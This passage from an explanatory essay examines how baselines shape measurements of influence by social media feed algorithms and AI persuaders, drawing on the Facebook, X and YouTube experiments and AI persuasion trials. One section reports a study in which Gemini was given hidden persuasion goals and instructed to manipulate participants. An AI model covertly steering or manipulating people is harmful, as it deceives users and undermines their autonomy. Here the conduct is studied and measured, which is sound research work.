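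According to Anderson's *Notes to Coercion* (2023), Alan Wertheimer held in 1987 that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue in the claim. Defenders of contrastive claims give the same reply about influence. But Anderson adds that, on Wertheimer's analysis, the questions people care about most, such as when coercion is wrong and when it reduces the victim's responsibility, seem to require a moral baseline.

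Philosophers still use the concept of coercion despite these disagreements, though perhaps not as a single concept. Suppose someone threatens to break your window unless you kill a stranger. The threat is a wrongful interference with you, but it wouldn't excuse the killing. Mitchell Berman concluded in 2002 that no single conception of coercion covers wrongful interference, reduced blame and invalid consent. Others, such as Kimberly Ferzan, think the same conditions apply in each context but are harder to meet in some. Philosophers also still disagree about whether a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing anyone. Those who define coercion as illegitimate pressure say he isn't, and those who define it without moral terms say he is.

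One objection to the moral definitions of coercion also applies to influence. If we call a proposal coercive because it is wrong, we can't then say it is wrong because it is coercive. Likewise, if a regulator picks the non-steering assistant as the baseline because steering is wrong, the resulting 4 points measure how much difference the steering made, but they can't be the regulator's evidence that steering is wrong.

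A court may have to choose a baseline to decide whether a particular proposal was a threat. Someone measuring influence can often avoid choosing by reporting both results, 4 points and 12 points, with the baseline for each.

### Ranking only where the baselines agree

A researcher who reports several baselines can also rank systems without deciding which baseline is best. One system counts as more influential than another only if it is more influential under every reported baseline. In an invented trial, researchers randomly assigned similar people to three assistants. Average support for a policy started at 40 and would have reached 50 without any assistant.

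| Assistant | Final support | Final support without its steering | Change since start | Compared with no assistant | Compared with no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 58 | +22 | +12 | +4 |
| B | 58 | 51 | +18 | +8 | +7 |
| C | 53 | 52 | +13 | +3 | +1 |

C has the least influence under all three baselines, so a school that wants the least influential assistant can choose C without deciding which baseline is right. A has more influence than B under the first two baselines but less under the third. To choose between A and B, the school must decide whether it cares about how much an assistant changes its pupils' views or about how much of that change comes from steering.

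Agreement between baselines can be weaker evidence than it looks. The first two comparisons were bound to produce the same order because each subtracts the same number (40 in one, 50 in the other) from every assistant's result. Only the third could have changed the order, because it uses a different baseline for each assistant. A company that shows its product comes out best under ten shared baselines has therefore given no more evidence than if it had used one.

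Adding a baseline can break a ranking but can't restore a broken one. If someone adds the distance from an ideal of 70, C comes out worst because it leaves people 17 points short, and the three assistants can no longer be ranked. The school could reasonably leave this comparison out if it is asking how much the assistants change people, because the distance from an ideal doesn't measure that. That reason wouldn't justify leaving out the third column.

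### When every possible self must agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a different way to avoid choosing, which applies to preferences rather than baselines. They keep inaction as the only baseline and let every version of the person judge the result. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ in } \Theta,$$

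where $\Theta$ contains every state of mind the person could reach under some policy, and $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score by the standards of the person in state $\theta$. If several policies pass, the system must pick one that no other passing policy improves on for one self without making it worse for another.

This test has the advantage of never adding one self's score to another's. Weighted averages gave both Bob and his conspiracy-theorist self a reason to exaggerate, but this test uses only the order in which each self ranks the policies, so exaggerating would help neither of them.

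To see why only inaction passes in Bob's case, suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories in $k$ of ten steps. The unexposed Bob scores each of these −100 and each of the others 10, so his total is

$$-100k + 10(10 - k) = 100 - 110k.$$

Inaction gives the unexposed Bob 100, and a single exposure reduces this to −10, so he rejects every policy with any exposure. The converted Bob's total is $200k - 1000$, so he wants as many exposures as possible, but his support can't make up for the unexposed Bob's objection. Diana, whose trainer could nudge her off the couch, has the same scores, so the test rules out the nudge too.

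The test does allow some influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook would rather have become a cook and the future teacher a teacher, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying undecided is worst. Persuasion towards either career therefore passes the test, and inaction fails. This partly answers Kanwal and Tran, who object that inaction always passes and that the test would often recommend it. But the test gives no basis for choosing which career the system should promote. If the system's maker also sold cookery courses, the system could steer everyone in Taylor's position towards cooking and still pass.

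Requiring unanimity can also permit influence that seems objectionable. Suppose the man who drinks too little water is frightened into aiming for three units a day. This is permitted because each of his possible selves prefers the two units he then drinks to the one he drank before. Carroll and colleagues describe this outcome as hard to assess. Their reward functions score what happens to the man but have no explicit way to score his becoming more anxious, so none of his selves can object to that. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions let people evaluate changes in their own preferences.

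A more basic problem is that inaction passes by definition, because the test compares each option with inaction, and inaction can't be worse than itself for any self. Any self can veto a departure from inaction, but even the converted Bob, who scores ten steps of inaction at −1,000, can't veto inaction.

The unanimity rule protected Bob in the original case because the baseline happened to be good for him. Suppose instead that he already uses a feed that shows him conspiracy theories at every step, and the test compares each policy with leaving that feed alone. The converted Bob scores this baseline at +1,000 and any reduction in exposure lower, so he vetoes every improvement, although the unexposed Bob scores the same feed at −1,000. Carroll and colleagues recognise the risk of "privileging inaction" and add that if only inaction passes, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the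 system at all.

### Who picks the question

A critic could object that this only moves the problem from choosing a baseline to choosing a question, because whoever chooses the question also determines the answer. For the same invented year, the company can report 1 point while its opponents report 22.

It's true that choosing which question gets studied is a form of power, much like the control of the agenda that Bachrach and Baratz described. But the choice doesn't determine what the evidence will show. If the company compares itself with its rival and the rival's users turn out to be at 45, the answer will be 17 points instead of 1. The choice can also be criticized if the question doesn't fit the decision that somebody has to make. If a regulator asks whether the company steered its users, "no more than our rival" doesn't answer the question, since both companies may have been steering.

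It also matters whether someone declares a value judgement or hides it. In "This feed moved users 8 points away from their natural preferences", the judgement is hidden, because calling the baseline "natural" implies that people ought to develop that way. "This feed moved users 8 points compared with a random feed" names the baseline, so readers can question the choice. A regulator who writes "compared with an assistant that presents both sides of a disputed question" also makes a value judgement, but opponents can dispute it before the measurement starts. Recording the baseline before anyone sees the results also prevents the company from later choosing the one that makes it look best.

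Declaring a baseline is much less useful if nobody else can try another one. Stray and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers who measure amplification often work for a platform or closely with one, which may limit their independence as expert witnesses. A company that reports "1 point compared with our rival" discloses its baseline. But if only the company can switch the steering off and measure the result, critics who dispute that baseline have no way to discover the 4-point difference from no steering.

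## How far results change when the comparison changes

The choice of baseline would matter little in practice if different baselines gave similar results. Researchers have run enough trials of social media feeds and AI chatbots to check this, although many of the trials also differ in participants, topics and length.

### Leaving a platform or changing its feed

One way to measure a platform's influence is to pay people to leave it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,700 American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections or to keep using them. Leaving Facebook reduced an index of political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 44th percentile.

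Allcott and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment before the 2020 presidential election (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). It included about 20,000 Facebook users and nearly 16,000 Instagram users. Some left the platform for six weeks, while the control group left for one. This time the effect on polarisation was close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Both experiments compared using Facebook with not using it, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from something other than the baseline, such as the election, the participants or the questions.

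Leaving a platform removes friends' posts, news, advertisements and the ranking algorithm at once. To isolate the algorithm, Guess and colleagues moved some users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). They studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change.

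*Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) also used a chronological baseline, drawn from the 1% of users whom Twitter had kept off its algorithmic timeline since 2016. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm increased the reach of the mainstream right more than that of the mainstream left. In Canada, it raised the reach of Conservative politicians' tweets by 167% and Liberals' by 43%. This doesn't contradict the Facebook result, because the study measured what people saw, not what they thought.

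In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues had programs first watch the videos that a real user had watched. One program then continued with the user's actual choices, while others chose only from YouTube's recommendations. Those that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material, especially when the user's history was very partisan.

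YouTube's recommender seems to moderate what users watch when the baseline is what they chose for themselves. But earlier recommendations may have influenced those choices, and the same users might have watched even milder videos on a YouTube with no recommender. The method also relies on programs, which have no opinions to change, so it can't measure influence on what people believe.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

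Most people on Facebook already had the algorithmic feed, so Guess and colleagues tested the effect of removing it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both removing the algorithmic feed and introducing it. They could run the experiment without the company's help because, in 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only accounts they followed.

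They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, and 4,965 completed the study. About 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people from both groups to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. These were the results for the four combinations:

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithmic, then chronological |
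|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised all four figures by about 4 to 7 points, while switching it off changed none of them significantly. After seven weeks, people who had started using the algorithm and people who had stopped both looked much like those who had used it all along.

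Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.124 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.017 standard deviations in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. An opposite effect of the same size would have moved it about 0.124 the other way.

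A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another don't by themselves show that the two effects differ in size. Adding the effects tests this, because equal and opposite effects would sum to zero. The sum here is 0.141, with a standard error of roughly 0.05. It is nearly three standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry. The evidence is weaker for some individual questions, such as the one on the investigations of Trump, where the sum is less than two standard errors from zero.

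Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that they had expected some effect on political attitudes, but not such a one-directional one.

If they had tested only what happens when the algorithm is switched off, they would have had about three quarters of their sample and would have found no political effect. Ignoring people's original feeds would have been almost as misleading. A comparison of everyone assigned to the algorithmic feed with everyone assigned to the chronological one would have given an effect of about

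$$0.24 \times 0.124 - 0.76 \times 0.017 \approx 0.017$$

standard deviations, about a seventh of the effect of switching the algorithm on.

Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

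### What remains when the algorithm is off

The accounts people follow probably explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. People who switched it on started following more conservative activists, and people who switched it off mostly kept following the same accounts as before. A chronological feed consists of posts from the accounts a person follows, so some of the algorithm's effects remain after it is switched off.

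Gauthier and colleagues checked this by examining each person's chronological feed, whether or not the person was using it. For people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (a relative increase of 60%) than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups showed no such difference before the experiment. Only 599 people supplied their feeds at the end, and the confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

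This is direct evidence for part of the argument from past influence. Let $A$ be a person's views with the algorithm, $O$ their views after someone turns it off, and $N$ their views if they had never had it. Then

$$A - N = (A - O) + (O - N).$$

An experiment that turns the algorithm off measures only $A - O$, the part of its influence that disappears within a few weeks, and leaves out $O - N$, the part that persists. Someone who treats "off" as the untouched state assumes that $O - N$ is zero. If the two groups on X would respond alike, $A - O$ is about −0.017 and $A - N$ is 0.124, so $O - N$ is about 0.141 and all of the measured influence persists.

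But the two groups may not respond alike, because people had chosen their own feeds before the study. The chronological users were slightly older and more educated, and more of them were white. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the asymmetry remained, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. A better test would switch the algorithm on for a random group of chronological users and then, after seven weeks, switch it off again for half of them.

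Many of the chronological users had probably also used the algorithmic feed at some point, because it was X's default and they had to choose to leave it. Twitter's group from 2016 comes closer to $N$, because its members had never had the algorithmic timeline, but Huszár and colleagues didn't measure their opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that persistence may also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect on Facebook and Instagram. Deactivation removes both the algorithm and the posts from accounts people follow, which might be why it sometimes changes political views when a chronological feed doesn't. This explanation is plausible but untested on Facebook, where a test would need users who had never had the algorithm. X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020 in content and ownership. Perhaps Facebook's algorithm simply had little effect on the attitudes Guess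 and colleagues measured.

### Chatbots compared with silence, text and people

Trials of AI persuasion have less of this problem, because participants usually encounter the persuader for the first time in the experiment. Researchers can also assign different participants to different alternatives in the same trial.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared conversations with a chatbot to both no persuasion and a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Its three experiments had 76,977 British participants, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points, or 41%, more than its written message did. These figures imply that the message changed opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10, so the conversation's effect is about 10 points compared with no persuasion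 but about 3 compared with the written message.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues added human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants typed messages to an AI or a human persuader about one of ten British policy questions, typically for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

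| Alternative to the AI persuader | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 12.9 |
| Random online workers | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The differences add up. Random workers moved opinions 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 8.2 points more than the workers did, which puts the AI 12.9 points above the neutral chat. The last row needs more care because it comes from a separate estimate for the second experiment, and the equivalent figure for the debaters before coaching is 6.0, not 4.6.

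If a campaign uses the AI to message voters nobody would otherwise contact, the 12.9 points are the best guide. If it replaces professional canvassers who already message those voters, the expected gain is 5.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy, which varied widely between AI models. Whether AI persuasion leaves people better informed depends on how accurate it is compared with the campaigning they would otherwise encounter.

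In a second condition, the researchers made the AI write messages about as short and slow as the debaters'. Its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. This condition changed the persuader rather than the baseline, and the result suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the restricted one made 12.

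The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI, a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity, or an AI that didn't discuss donating. Compared with the AI that didn't discuss donating, the first AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

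The AI was therefore more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio depends on subtracting what people gave after a neutral chat. It is also less certain than the 14.7-pence difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

### When the control group reads one-sided cards

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues used a control group that researchers were also trying to persuade. The study had 10,101 participants, with 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each person took part in one session about public policy, investment or health supplements. The researchers randomly assigned roughly a third of them to each of three conditions:

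- In the *explicit* condition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- In the *non-explicit* condition, the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or make things up.
- In the control condition, people turned over information cards that favoured one side.

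Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a belief as *strengthened* if someone who was neutral or already on the favoured side moved at least halfway from their first score to that end of the scale. They counted it as *flipped* if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. The published counts give these approximate percentages:

| Task and outcome | Explicit | Non-explicit | Cards |
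|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Investment: flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy task, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative cues in the explicit condition and 8.8% in the non-explicit one. Both conditions changed beliefs more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Both also made people more willing to sign a petition (about 40% and 39%, compared with 34% for the cards), again with no significant difference between the two. Willingness to donate part of a bonus to a fictitious campaign group did not differ significantly between any of the three groups.

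Akbulut and colleagues measure conduct, which process standards apply to, separately from persuasion because of results like these. But in the health task, the explicit condition strengthened and flipped more beliefs than the non-explicit one, and in the investment task it strengthened more beliefs.

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy task, using a language model as the judge. The judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples chosen by experts but only 57% accurate on a harder set labelled by other people. The two AI conditions also differed in more than one way, because only the non-explicit instructions prohibited misinformation.

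The health task shows how much the comparison with the cards matters. The non-explicit AI strengthened 50% of beliefs and the cards 58%, a significant difference. The odds of strengthening a belief were 0.73 times as high with the AI as with the cards. The study had no group that received neither, so we can't conclude that talking to the AI made people less confident. For example, if 30% of people would have strengthened their view without any persuasion, the AI raised this share by 20 points and the cards raised it by 28. If the figure was 55%, the AI lowered it by 5 points and the cards raised it by 3.

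The cards also affect how the three topics compare. Akbulut and colleagues describe the AI as most effective in the investment task, followed by the policy task and then the health task. The odds of a strengthened belief in the explicit condition were 4.76 times those for the cards in the investment task, 1.46 times in the policy task and 1.04 times in the health task. But the shares of people whose beliefs the AI strengthened were in the opposite order, at 49% for investment, 56% for policy and 59% for health. The investment task ranks first against the cards largely because its cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs.

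The raw shares aren't a better measure of the AI's influence, because people may be readier to change their minds about supplements than about investments whatever they are shown. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the more effective health cards could partly explain the differences between topics. They presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups and the investment cards as analysts' opinions. But the AI may also have been less persuasive about health, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic. Separating these explanations would require an untreated group for each topic.

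### Which differences the baseline explains

Results from two trials can differ for many reasons, and only some of the contrasts above come close to changing the baseline alone.

| Results being compared | What differs besides the baseline |
|---|---|
| A chatbot against no persuasion or a written message | Little, because random assignment took place within the same experiments |
| An AI persuader against a neutral chat or various people | For canvassers and coached debaters, the experiment and some of the AI models |
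| X's algorithm switched on or off | The users, who had chosen their original feeds |
| Gemini's effects on policy, investment and health beliefs | The topic, the questions and the style of the cards |
| Facebook's feed in 2020 and X's in 2023 | The platform, year, users and questions |
| Leaving Facebook in 2018 or in 2020 | Mostly the election, sample and length, since the baseline was similar |

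In the trials that hold most other things constant, changing the baseline reduced the chatbot's measured effect from 10 points to 3 and the AI persuader's from about 13 to about 5, but reversed neither. On X, the conclusion depends on the comparison. The results for switching off, taken alone, would suggest no political influence, while those for switching on would suggest a shift to the right. Since different people took part in the two comparisons, we can't attribute all of that difference to the baseline.

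Results also vary by population, but comparing the AI's influence across countries requires a baseline in each. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States in how often they changed their beliefs or took the actions on offer. They pooled the experimental conditions for these tests, so the results show how readily people in each country changed or acted, not how much of this the AI caused. If Indian participants were more willing to donate after any kind of message, the same difference would appear even if the AI had no more influence in India than elsewhere.

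### After the conversation ends

How long researchers wait before measuring an effect can change the result more than the choice of baseline does. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's advantage over people shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. For donations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect about four and a half months later.

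Waiting reduced the AI's effect to about a seventh of its original size, whereas replacing the neutral chat with elite debaters reduced it to just over a third. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. The follow-ups used different models and participants, so their results can't be plotted as a single curve, but together they suggest that a large immediate effect poorly predicts what people will think a year later.

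These results don't show what happens when someone talks to an AI every day. Each conversation might restore an effect that was fading, or people might stop responding to arguments they had heard before. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the consequences of the AI's advantage may depend on how often people talk to it. A trial with so few conversations can't measure that.

The social media experiments lasted longer, but only between four weeks and three months. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X study works, suggests that opinions about current issues may change faster than political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. If so, a seven-week experiment would find no effect on partisanship even if the algorithm was slowly changing it.

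None of these trials can measure how people form preferences over years. Someone who has used an algorithmic feed since age 13 may have acquired their interest in politics, their sense of which subjects matter and many of their friends while using it. Turning the feed off when they are 30 won't show what they would have cared about without it, and neither will turning it on for a 50-year-old who prefers a chronological feed.

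A platform could study this by surveying a group like Twitter's for many years, but the algorithm would still affect the group's members through the people around them.
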